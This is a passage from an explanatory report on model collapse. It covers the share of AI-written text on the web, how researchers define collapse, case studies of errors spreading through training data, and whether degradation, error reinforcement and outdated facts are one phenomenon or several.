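| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is even higher, at 33 percent. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which removed about 40 percent of the archive. Removing the same share from Pew's sample would raise its 10 percent to only about 17, even if none of the removed pages were AI-written. The correction for missed AI text may account for much of the remaining gap, but neither study confirms this. A tenth to a quarter is a reasonable range for the web as a whole, and the share is rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025,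 up from 4.6 in the two years before.

These figures don't measure the share of AI text in any model's training data. Training data often includes filtered text from Common Crawl, but developers choose which pages to keep and how much weight to give them. AI text is also less common on central sites, meaning those that other important sites link to. Its share was 11.6 percent in the most central group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent in the least central group.

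The share also doesn't measure how closed the loop is, because both studies include pages that a person wrote and AI edited. A baker's notes on a new flour, tidied up by a chatbot, add information that no model had, while a page of recipes generated from a one-line prompt may add none.

Some of the models' verbal habits have already spread to the web. In web pages with known dates, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes roughly doubled between early 2023 and 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. A set of words that models overuse, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000, mostly by late 2023. Later models trained on these pages will learn the habits as normal usage. A bias could grow this way from one generation to the next, but word counts from web pages don't show that it has grown in the models.

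### What the progress of leading models shows

Leading models kept improving through 2026. Their training data almost certainly included model output, because they learn from the web, where the amount of such text has grown since 2023. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own answers, usually using scores from an outside source. The models' continued improvement is evidence against the claim, suggested by some early news coverage, that any substantial amount of synthetic data ruins a model.

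Synthetic data may have harmed models even though they kept improving. Developers were also using more computing power, more data and better methods, so the models might have improved more with human text alone. To find out, a developer would have to train two large models that differed only in whether their training data included model output.

A model's average score can also improve while it loses rare knowledge. Suppose 1 percent of a test's questions concern obscure facts. A new model answers 30 percent of these correctly, down from 50 percent for its predecessor, but accuracy on the other questions rises from 80 to 85 percent. The overall score rises from 79.7 to about 84.5 percent, and few people would notice the loss. The small models in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* likewise lost variety before their usual scores got worse.

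Schaeffer and colleagues consider loss of diversity a real problem that is "happening now", and cite several studies from 2024. They also say it is unclear how much synthetic data adds to changes that would happen anyway. For example, a model may have learned from people's ratings to give everyone similar answers, without ever having trained on an earlier model's text.

### The conditions under which developers train

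To judge which laboratory results apply to leading models, Schaeffer and colleagues described five trends in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text:

- Computing power is growing. Meta used about 2,000 graphics processors to train the first Llama model, 4,000 for Llama 2 and 16,000 for Llama 3.
- Data sets are growing too, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The supply of text is limited, but one estimate puts it at about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens.
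- Data quality is improving, because developers filter better and newer models write better text.
- Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. Nobody deletes the web after training a model.
- The real share of the data is falling, though whether it will approach zero is uncertain.

The fourth condition matters most for their argument, since accumulation kept errors bounded in most of the experiments that compared it with replacement. They therefore forecast that a model's average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, but that some of the tail will be lost. They can't say how much or how quickly.

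These trends protect typical text better than rare text. A filter that improves the typical page may throw out rare but valid text, as several of Le's filters did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already have archives of what people wrote before 2022, but these archives can't supply facts that have changed since.

The experiments also differ from practice in that, as far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, no developer of a leading model has started pretraining from the previous model's weights. Le's OPT-125m models always started from earlier weights, which seem to have restored rare words missing from the training set. A model pretrained from scratch can learn about the caraway rye only from the text its developers kept.

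The list also leaves out the later stages of training. Schaeffer and colleagues chose pretraining because mistakes there are expensive, and they acknowledge that other settings may matter. Reinforcement learning can feed a model's outputs back into its training much more often, with thousands of rounds in a single run. The web's huge supply of old text offers little protection if the reward is based on the model's own majority answer.

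Few experiments come close to these conditions. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues introduced collapsebench, software that runs the whole cycle of generating, selecting and training so that different teams can compare results. They used it to study continual pretraining, in which a trained model goes on learning from large amounts of general text. When the synthetic share of the data was high, accuracy fell consistently over the rounds, and realistic data selection only partly reduced the damage.

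This result is a reason not to assume that ordinary filtering will be enough. The decline appeared where synthetic data was plentiful, however, so we can't infer from it what happens at the shares now found on the web. In a smaller test with a more reassuring result, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. Their synthetic text came from a single generation, so the test doesn't show what happens over repeated rounds. They also found that cleaning becomes risky once the developer removes more text than was synthetic.

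### How long would total collapse take?

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long a model would take to lose all its variety. They used the resampled frequency table, drawing $D$ items in each generation, and defined total collapse as the point where only one item is left. They state that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the original distribution, or $D \log N$ for $N$ equally common items. They conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

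Population genetics offers a way to check this estimate. Every entry in a table is a copy of some entry in the table before, so one can trace its ancestry backwards. Two entries have the same parent with probability $1/D$. When $k$ separate lines of descent remain, they form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and it takes about $D$ divided by that number of generations for two of the lines to merge. Adding up the waits until a single line is left gives

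$$\sum_{k=2}^{D} \frac{2D}{k(k-1)} = 2D\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right) \approx 2D.$$

Entries are all identical once they descend from the same original entry, so total collapse takes at most about $2D$ generations on average, however many different items there were at the start. The entropy formula therefore can't be right in general, even though Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations confirmed it. For 50,000 equally common items, it gives about $10.8D$ generations, more than five times the limit. By the same ancestry argument, collapse takes about $1.4D$ generations for two equally common items, and the time rises towards $2D$ as the number of items grows.

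The correction doesn't change the conclusion in practice. If $D$ is a quadrillion, the limit is two quadrillion generations, and developers release perhaps one or two a year.

Rare items disappear much faster than overall variety does. Whether $D$ is a hundred or a quadrillion, an item that appears only once has about a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation. In a collection of a million facts, each stated once, about 370,000 would be missing from the first synthetic copy and about 840,000 from the tenth, though the collection as a whole would look nearly as varied as before.

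Developers who keep the old data prevent this loss in the collection itself. The calculation is more relevant to facts that reach a model only through other models' text, such as a local detail from a web page that has since disappeared. It also assumes that the model learns every item it sees, but a neural network may fail to learn a fact it saw only once.

### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

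The best-documented case of an error in circulation is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that sounds like a laboratory technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. Digitising software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

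To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, whereas the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The test shows that models learned the error and that it persisted across several versions. The source is less clear, but Snoswell and colleagues consider Common Crawl the most likely one, based on what is publicly known about each model's training data. Because the prompts came from the original articles, a model might have completed them from memory of the faulty scan and still be unlikely to use the phrase elsewhere.

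The rest of the loop is inferred. The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, which is consistent with scientists using chatbots to write, and at least one screening tool flags it as a possible sign of AI text. But the researchers did not show that a model had put it into any particular paper, or that later models had learned it from earlier models' output. GPT-4o could have learned it from the same scans as GPT-3, in which case the error persisted without any recursive self-training.

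People had several chances to stop the error. The publisher Elsevier defended the term before issuing a correction. Deleting every page that contains the term would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong, from which a model could learn to avoid it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can repeat factual errors from their training text, but that later stages of training reduce some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct these because they know about them, but an obscure phrase from microbiology is much less likely to attract anyone's attention.

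### Wikipedias in small languages

A language with few writers online is more exposed, because a handful of people with translation software can produce much of its text. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions decided to close the edition in Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reports that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and that machine-generated text, first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense. A single active administrator with expertise in the language had been finding and deleting it. Eurac Research's *Greenland* also says the edition was written largely by people who didn't speak the language and relied on machine translation.

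In *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) describe how automatic translation of English articles through fixed templates overwhelmed the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia with low-quality text that did not represent Egyptians' culture or dialect. They built systems to identify such articles because researchers often train language software on Wikipedia, especially for languages with little other text.

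In both cases, there is good evidence that machine output entered a collection of the kind that developers use for training. Machine translators or language models probably then learned from these pages, but this has not been demonstrated. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) makes it more plausible, as it reports training small models on translated web text and cautions that they may reproduce patterns in that text. It remains a conjecture that the resulting models translated into Greenlandic or Egyptian Arabic worse than they would have otherwise. The Egyptian case may not have begun with a language model, because a simple program is enough to fill in templates.

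Surveys of the web don't show how common AI text is in small languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of pages without any English contain AI text, about half the share for English-only pages. This is an average over all other languages, so the share in a language as small as Greenlandic could be far higher while hardly changing the average. A direct test would be to train two translation models, one with the machine-translated pages and one without, and have fluent speakers compare the results.

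## What do researchers mean by "model collapse"?

Suppose the translation model trained on machine-translated pages handled everyday sentences as well as the other model, but had lost many rare words. Some researchers would call this model collapse and others would not, because they use the term for different kinds of harm.

Schaeffer and colleagues documented these differences in March 2025 by annotating 28 prominent papers by hand. They recorded whether each paper defined the term explicitly, either mathematically or in a precise description that did not depend on the paper's results, and worked out which definition each proof or experiment relied on. They found eight definitions in all. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some relied on several.

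### Eight definitions

The eight definitions fall into three groups. In the first, the model's average error on real data (the population risk) increases. In the second, the model's distribution changes shape. The third contains only one definition, in which extra training data becomes less valuable.

| Family | Definition | Measure | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Catastrophic rise | Average error on real data | The error rises quickly and severely, though papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined. |
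| Error | Any rise | Average error on real data | The error is higher than it would be after training on real data alone. |
| Error | Divergence | Average error over many generations | The error grows without limit. |
| Shape | Vanishing variance | Variance or diversity of the output | The variance approaches zero, so the model ends up producing nearly the same thing every time. |
| Shape | Lost or blended modes | Separate clusters in the data | A cluster disappears or merges with another. |
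| Shape | Lost tail | Coverage of rare data | Rare data becomes under-represented or disappears. |
| Shape | Invented data | Output outside the range of the real data | The models begin to produce such output. |
| Value of data | Changed scaling law | How error falls as training data grows | The error falls differently from the way it does with real data. |

Some of these imply others. An error that jumps or grows without limit has certainly risen, and a model whose variance has vanished has also lost its tail and all but one of its clusters. Otherwise, the definitions can easily come apart, as the bread recipes show:

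- *Lost tail.* A model forgets the caraway rye, but thanks to thousands of extra examples it writes better recipes for white bread than it would have with human recipes alone. Its average error is lower.
- *Blended modes.* A model gives rolls and loaves the same baking time of half an hour, but still writes the rye recipe as often as it should.
- *Invented data.* A few recipes call for a flour that no mill has ever made, and the rest are as good and as varied as before.
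- *Changed scaling law.* A developer doubles the size of the cookbook and gains less than the last doubling brought. Every model is still better than the one before.

Even the definitions based on error can conflict. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained diffusion models to generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, replacing the data in every generation. The loss rose significantly in the first generation trained on synthetic data, then changed little. That might count as a catastrophic rise, but there is little sign of divergence. In kernel density estimation with accumulating data, the error can diverge, but so slowly that no developer would notice.

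### How the meaning shifts within a paper

Schaeffer and colleagues used the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues to show how easily a paper can shift between definitions of collapse. They chose it partly because it defines its terms, and said they did not mean to single it out. The preprint defines early collapse as losing the tails of the distribution and late collapse as blending its modes, but the diverging error in its bell-curve proof comes from drift in the mean. Schaeffer and colleagues think the results of its language-model experiment count as collapse because later models invented data, producing text that the first model never would have.

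This criticism fits the preprint better than the *Nature* version. In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues' definition of late collapse mentions reduced variance instead of blended modes, which matches their proof that the variance vanishes.

The meaning still shifts within the *Nature* paper. In the abstract, "model collapse" means the disappearance of the tails. The formal definition covers a whole process in which polluted training data leads models to "mis-perceive reality". In the language-model section, the evidence for collapse is that text to which the first model assigns high probability becomes more common.

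Schaeffer and colleagues may also be too lenient about the language-model experiment. They say the results suggest no collapse in the sense of divergence, blended modes or a lost tail. But the output shifted towards probable text, as we would expect if rare text were disappearing, although the sampling method, beam search, also favours probable text. The results clearly meet the strict definition of collapse as any rise in error, because later models settled at a higher perplexity than the first.

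Critics of the alarm have also used the term loosely. *Comments on Shumailov et al*, which Schaeffer posted after the *Nature* paper appeared, first uses "collapse" to mean the vanishing variance of a bell curve. It then cites lower perplexity in a language model as evidence that some real data helps, as if both experiments measured the same thing. It concludes that collapse is not a significant threat under current practices.

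Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as "notably worsening error" in their experiments and as error that grows without bound, however slowly, in their theory. The abstract reports that accumulating data avoids collapse, but the section on generated faces, where the error kept rising, says only that accumulation slows collapse. A few generations can't show whether a slowly rising error would eventually level off. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who wrote the survey with two others, also worked on this paper, so they were taking part in the dispute that the survey tries to clarify.

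### One chart, two conclusions

Papers disagree most clearly about a chain of StyleGAN2 image generators. The team that coined "model autophagy disorder" trained the chain on photographs of faces, with synthetic images accumulating alongside the real ones. They measured its error by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image-recognition network detects in real and generated pictures; lower is better. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

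Nobody disputed the measurements, but the team that trained the generators treated this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues wrote that the same chart was more consistent with accumulation avoiding collapse than merely delaying it, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the dispute to an unstated definition, but the team did define its own term. A chain has model autophagy disorder if its expected distance from the real data increases with each generation. This definition doesn't settle the dispute either, because the distance increased for five generations and then stopped increasing. In a footnote, Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that other researchers use similar terms for different properties of the error, and they give this team as an example.

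Several members of the team later introduced terms that describe the chart better. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, distinguish between mitigating the disorder and preventing it. Let $d_1$ be the first model's expected distance from the real data and $d_\infty$ the distance after unlimited generations. Then:

- the disorder is *mitigated* if $d_\infty$ is finite but greater than $d_1$;
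- the disorder is *prevented* if $d_\infty \le d_1$.

They associate "model collapse" with training only on synthetic data, where the expected distance goes to infinity. In these terms, accumulation mitigated the disorder in the StyleGAN2 chain but did not prevent it, and both teams could accept that description. Alemohammad and colleagues also describe the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues as mitigation. They published this seven months before the survey appeared, so they were not replying to it.

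The same paper presents a method that can prevent the disorder. The developer trains a model on real images, samples from it, and fine-tunes a copy on the samples. The difference between the copy and the original shows how self-training changes a model, so the developer adjusts the original in the opposite direction and uses it to generate new images. On a collection of 1.28 million photographs, the original model had a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 2.56, the fine-tuned copy had 6.07, and the adjusted model had 1.73. With suitable settings, the researchers repeated the procedure for 100 generations without degradation.

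### Two simple loops under three definitions

The definitions conflict even where the mathematics is fully known. Besides the bell-curve loop, theorists often study a regression loop, in which the developer feeds inputs to the current model, adds random noise to its answers, and fits the next model to the results. Schaeffer and colleagues use the regression loop as a case study, and *Context Collapse* analyses both loops. The table combines their findings.

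| Loop | Does the expected error rise? | Does the error grow without limit? | Does the variance vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, replace | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regression, accumulate | Yes | No | No |
| Bell curve, replace | Yes | On average, but not in a single run | Yes |
| Bell curve, accumulate | Yes | No | No |

With replacement, the two loops fail in different ways. In the regression loop, the variance can't vanish because the developer adds the same amount of noise in every generation. In the bell-curve loop, each model estimates the spread from the previous model's samples, so the spread can shrink.

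In the regression loop, whether the error goes to infinity in a single run depends on the number of input variables. *Context Collapse* proves that it almost surely does when there are at least three. The model's weights follow a random walk, which in three or more dimensions eventually leaves any bounded region permanently. With only one or two variables, the walk keeps coming back, so the error would repeatedly exceed any limit and then return almost to zero.

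The choice of error measure can also change the answer. Suppose that real baking times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and that a late model in the bell-curve loop has the right mean but a standard deviation of only half a minute. The Wasserstein distance between the two curves is 4.5 minutes, and it can't exceed 5 minutes however much further the spread shrinks. But the usual logarithmic loss exceeds its minimum by

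$$\ln\frac{0.5}{5} + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} - \frac12 \approx 47,$$

and if the spread halves again, the excess is about 197. As the spread vanishes, this loss grows without limit because the model gives almost no probability to most real baking times. One researcher could therefore report that the error diverges and another that it doesn't, about the same run and using the same definition.

### Reporting each harm separately

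Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "model collapse profile" rather than recommending any one definition. Researchers would use it to describe the different ways a chain of models gets worse and how long each takes. Papers on the harms of synthetic data would then specify which parts of the profile they had studied. One reason is that different harms affect different people. Invented facts are especially damaging to a company that runs a search engine, whereas losing the tail of the distribution can do more harm to marginalised groups.

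Le's experiment with OPT-125m shows what a profile might look like and why it is more informative than saying that the models collapsed. Without fresh text, the error rose (perplexity roughly doubled over ten generations) and part of the tail was lost (41 percent of the rare words disappeared from the training set). Ten generations are too few to show whether the error would diverge. Each training set was the same size, so the experiment can't be used to study scaling laws.

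In their survey's own forecast, Schaeffer and colleagues also treat average error, the tail and scaling laws separately. On scaling laws, they say only that these may change. Synthetic data could relieve a shortage of training text, but each additional token might then improve the model less.

The survey reported no known work connecting the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any kind of collapse other than rising error. Later research has shown that accumulation also protects the variance of a bell curve and the rare words in Le's trigram models. These are very simple models, so the evidence that accumulation protects anything besides average error remains thin.

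Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge several possible objections, which they call "valid points". Their eight definitions may not cover the whole literature, and they may have assigned some papers to the wrong definitions. Their assumptions about how developers train models may be wrong or become outdated. Someone might also argue that too much caution is better than too little, because a web full of poor synthetic text could hold back future models.

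### A reply on behalf of smaller communities

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) responded to the survey with their own position paper, *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*. They argue that model collapse, under any definition, will hurt communities with little data or money first and most. They admit to mixing definitions themselves ("We fall into the same trap here"), but they specify where they use each one. Their section on costs treats collapse as a changed scaling law, and their section on culture treats it as the loss of a distribution's tail.

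Jarvis and colleagues agree with much of the survey by Schaeffer and colleagues, including its forecast that some of the tail will be lost. They object mainly to its reassurance about timing. Schaeffer and colleagues based their estimate of trillions of models on the quadrillion tokens of public text, but many languages have only a tiny fraction of that. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that collapse will reach different communities at different rates. If they are right, a single profile for a model could hide the worst cases, and researchers would need one for each language or group.

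The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the need for extra data with a regression model, calculating how much a developer needs to cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01. With only real data, the training set has to grow from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, it has to grow to 100,000.

In the regression formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, that last figure applies only if the synthetic data is very poor. The formula adds a fixed amount to the error, equal to 0.01 times the error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data. The developer would need 100,000 examples only if that model's error were 0.9, nine times the starting error. If it were 0.1, about 11,000 would be enough.

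Jarvis and colleagues also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages. Languages such as Albanian and Indonesian had higher perplexity than English or French, so the researchers place them in the tail. After they added text generated by the model, perplexity fell in every language and the languages became harder to tell apart. They call the result preliminary. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so adding such text would lower perplexity even if no later model had degraded. A better test would be to train new models on the mixed text and measure which languages they handled worse.

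### How researchers have used the term since

Schaeffer and colleagues presented their survey at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2026 under a new title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*. The abstract still counted eight definitions. By then, some researchers had begun to say which definition they meant. *Context Collapse*, for example, cites the survey and examines divergence and vanishing variance separately.

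Others responded to the lack of agreement by adding a definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* objects to definitions based on average error over many runs, because the developer of a large model can afford only one run. It proposes that collapse occurs if, for some distance $\delta > 0$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\,\lim_{T\to\infty} P\big(\lVert \hat\theta_T - \theta^\star \rVert \ge \delta\big) = 1.$$

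Here $\hat\theta_T$ stands for the model's parameters after $T$ generations, $\theta^\star$ for the true parameters, and $n$ for the sample size. In words, a long enough chain of generations will almost certainly end up at least $\delta$ away from the true parameters, however large the samples are.

The result depends on the order of the limits. The bell-curve loop with replacement meets this definition because, for any fixed sample size, the spread eventually vanishes. If we instead fix the number of generations and let the samples grow, the parameters approach their true values and the probability goes to zero. Developers train few generations on enormous samples, so the reversed order describes their situation better.

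*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of model collapse, then follows the experimental approach of Shumailov and colleagues. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the survey's point that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. It describes collapse as reduced coverage of the original data and uses the term only for effects of training. It studies a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output without retraining, which does not necessarily make the sentences less diverse.

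Theorists also still treat collapse as a yes-or-no matter. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies which models in a network collapse when they learn from one another and the number of training cycles goes to infinity. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data comes from a stable model. The result is precise about the long run, but a developer who expects to train ten generations would also need to know how much worse the models get by then.

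The old usage persists in review articles. Xie and Hu (2026) define model collapse as performance that degrades as developers use more synthetic data over time. They list warning signs that belong to several of the survey's definitions, including falling diversity, flatter scaling curves and worse results on rare items. They write in their introduction that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion can cause it. The first statement matches a proof that a chain ends up repeating a single output. The second resembles Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that 1 percent synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving a model. A reader who takes "collapse" to mean the same thing in both statements could conclude that 1 percent synthetic data will eventually reduce a model to a single output, which neither result implies.

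## Is this one phenomenon or several?

Researchers who define "model collapse" differently could be measuring different effects of the same process. To find out whether degradation, error reinforcement and loss of grounding are one phenomenon, we have to compare what causes them and what stops them.

### What would make them one?

According to de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, a disease has an underlying mechanism that explains why its symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and prognosis tend to occur together. By a similar standard, the three effects would be one phenomenon if they had a common cause that made them regularly appear together, respond to the same cure and show up on the same measure.

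Scientists sometimes discover that something they took for one thing is two. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, discusses the patient H. M., who could learn new skills but could not retain new facts or events after surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Researchers concluded that the two kinds of memory depend on separate mechanisms, and stopped treating memory as a single ability.

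Craver warns that finding separate mechanisms is not always enough to justify a split. One kidney can fail while the other keeps working, but both do the same job in the same way, so nobody says there are two kinds of filtering. The mechanisms should also differ in their circumstances and history. Memory for skills and memory for events meet this standard. People acquire skills by practising and memories of events by living through them. Some of the simpler forms of learning evolved first, and even sea slugs have them.

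Craver applies the rule to activities and not to whole objects, since a mouse contains countless separate mechanisms and is still one mouse. Degradation over several generations happens to a chain of models, so it is closer to an activity, such as remembering, than to an object.

The rule still leaves room for judgement. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that convention always plays some part in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) explains one reason, which it calls the degree of abstraction problem. Two mechanisms that differ when described in detail may look identical in outline. The appropriate level of detail depends on whether we want to explain, prevent or treat a condition.

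### The case for one phenomenon

Zenil and colleagues' idea of a closed loop suggests that a lack of outside correction causes all three failures. The caraway rye disappears for good if nobody supplies the recipe again. The mistaken tablespoon of salt spreads if nobody tastes the bread, and the old amount of water stays in the recipe if nobody tests the new flour.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey. They rank the signals a system can use to check whether it has improved, from formal verifiers at the top to the model's self-assessment at the bottom. They trace self-confirming loops, model collapse and loss of diversity to relying on signals that are too weak. Le adds that the remedies known to work all bring in information from outside the loop.

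Le's equation for the share of correct facts also seems to unify the effects, because a fact lost in copying lowers that share as much as a fact that has gone out of date.

One equation can cover separate causes. Le uses the equation to separate lossy copying from staleness, which earlier analyses of collapse had merged. The equation leaves out error reinforcement, because it gives every correct fact the same chance of surviving a copy, whereas majority voting favours answers that are already common.

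The theory of cultural transmission covers error reinforcement as well as degradation. In the chain where "wrung" turned into "wringed", Guo and colleagues also tracked 50 types of sentence construction. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32 percent of its original diversity, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic ones, such as subject-verb-object, lasted 8.7.

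Guo and colleagues attribute all these changes to language passing repeatedly through imperfect learners. In their account, though, the effect depends on the learner's bias. A bias towards frequent forms removes rare constructions, while a bias towards simple rules makes verbs regular. The account also doesn't cover an outdated address that every model copies correctly.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* offers another common description, in which each generation compresses the data and loses some of it. That description doesn't cover the outdated address either, because copying it lost nothing. Even within degradation, the paper distinguishes two mechanisms, drift in the mean and shrinking variance.

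### Is "outside information" too general a cure?

Two different conditions can respond to the same remedy. Orange juice, for example, relieves thirst because it contains water and cures scurvy because it contains vitamin C.

Outside information is also a mixed remedy, because different kinds fix different failures. An archive of human recipes can restore the caraway rye, but a model can't learn from it that the mill has changed its flour. A current list of addresses corrects outdated ones but doesn't restore lost recipes. A baker who tests recipes can catch the tablespoon of salt but can't test a recipe that no model writes any more. We can call all of these "outside information" only by describing them very generally, which is Onishi and Serpico's problem of abstraction.

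A closed loop also doesn't have to get worse, since exact copies of a correct model stay correct as long as the world doesn't change. Larger samples slow the loss of rare items without adding any outside information. So the lack of correction explains why damage persists, but something else has to cause the damage, and that cause can vary.

Someone who sees a single phenomenon could reply that one origin can lead to several processes. Onishi and Serpico mention late-stage syphilis, in which the same cause produces different disease mechanisms depending on the context. A closed loop might likewise be the common origin of all three effects. This view is reasonable for prevention, because keeping several kinds of correction available better protects a developer against every effect. But fixing a problem that has already appeared still requires knowing which process is under way.

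The reply is also weak because degradation doesn't require a closed loop. The rye can vanish by chance even when a baker tests every recipe.

### Each effect can occur without the others

Rare items disappear from the resampled frequency table even though mistakes do not become more common on average. If the facts in the table never change, they do not go out of date either.

Errors can also spread without any loss of variety. Suppose the tablespoon of salt goes from one recipe in a hundred to half of all recipes. The chance that two randomly chosen recipes disagree about the salt, which is Zenil and colleagues' measure of diversity, rises from

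$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02 \quad \text{to} \quad 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

A developer who monitored only diversity would see an improvement while the recipes got worse. Average accuracy can also be misleading, because majority voting can raise it while reinforcing the model's errors on a minority of questions.

Facts go out of date even when copying is perfect and unbiased, if the world changes while the training text stays the same.

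The effects also arise in different circumstances, as Craver's test requires. Chance removes rare items when samples are finite, errors spread when something favours them, and facts become outdated when the world changes. The effects are therefore more like different kinds of phenomenon than separate instances of one kind.

These effects separate cleanly in simple examples but mix more in real models. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers, it became less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. This was partly unavoidable, because making one answer more probable leaves less probability for the others. Training on majority answers therefore reinforces errors and reduces variety in the same step.

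*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether the effects occur together. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave a model a trait, then repeatedly trained models on the output to see whether the trait would grow. In most settings, the trait stayed level or faded. Where it grew, the text usually also deteriorated into repetitive fragments or strings of emoji. In some cases a judge model still rated the text fairly coherent, but the sentences became much shorter.

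This supports a link between amplification and degradation, but the link is fragile, since changing only the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of sampling and training) generally removed the amplification. The researchers call collapse a "partial shield" against amplification, because a trait that ruins the text limits its own spread. The result also concerns traits that someone deliberately gave the model, and a false belief about history might spread without making the prose worse.

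### Causes, measures and cures

The table splits loss of grounding into two parts, outdated facts and the loss of all correction, because either can happen without the other.

| Effect | Cause | What reveals it | Larger samples | Retained old data | Fresh data | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare items disappear | Each training set is a finite sample | Coverage of rare items | Slow the loss | Protects items in the archive | Restores items it contains | Doesn't help unless it also favours variety |
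| An error spreads | A selection rule or the model's own bias favours it | Accuracy where the model is usually wrong | Slow it at most | Slows it | Limits it if the share is large enough | Stops it if it can detect the error |
| Facts go out of date | The world changes | Answers that used to be true | Don't help | Can make it worse | Corrects the facts it covers | Helps if it checks against the present |
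| The model loses outside correction | Examples, targets and judgements all come from the model | How long a planted error survives | Don't help | Corrects errors the archive contradicts | Corrects errors it contradicts | Corrects errors it can test |

No single measure tells the effects apart. Average error on current human data would eventually reflect any damage, but it wouldn't show the cause. More specialised measures miss some kinds of damage. *SIGMA* (2026) monitors collapse through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of texts. As texts become more alike, their embeddings vary in fewer directions. Measuring this variation can reveal a loss of variety, but replacing every current address with an old one might hardly change the measurement.

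Even for degradation alone, the choice of measure matters. Myakala and colleagues recommend measures that focus on the tail of a distribution, citing research in which collapse cuts off the tail instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures social bias separately, because the usual measures of collapse can't show whether training on synthetic data amplifies or reduces existing biases.

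The entry on larger samples and errors should distinguish training in a loop from training once. In a loop, extra samples from a biased model mostly reproduce its bias more precisely. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), which trained each model only once, found that models amplified bias less when their training sets were very small or very large, and concluded that collecting more data may help.

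Fresh data is the most widely useful cure, but the amount needed depends on the effect. Suppose a bias raises the odds of the tablespoon mistake by 10 percent in every generation. Human recipes, 1 percent of which contain the mistake, make up a fixed share $\alpha$ of each training set, and the latest model writes the rest. If we ignore chance, the mistake's share of the training set, $p_t$, follows

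$$p_{t+1} = 0.01\,\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1.1\,p_t}{1+0.1\,p_t}.$$

With 20 percent human recipes, the mistake settles at 1.6 percent of the training set. With 10 percent it settles at about 6 percent, and with 5 percent at about 46 percent.

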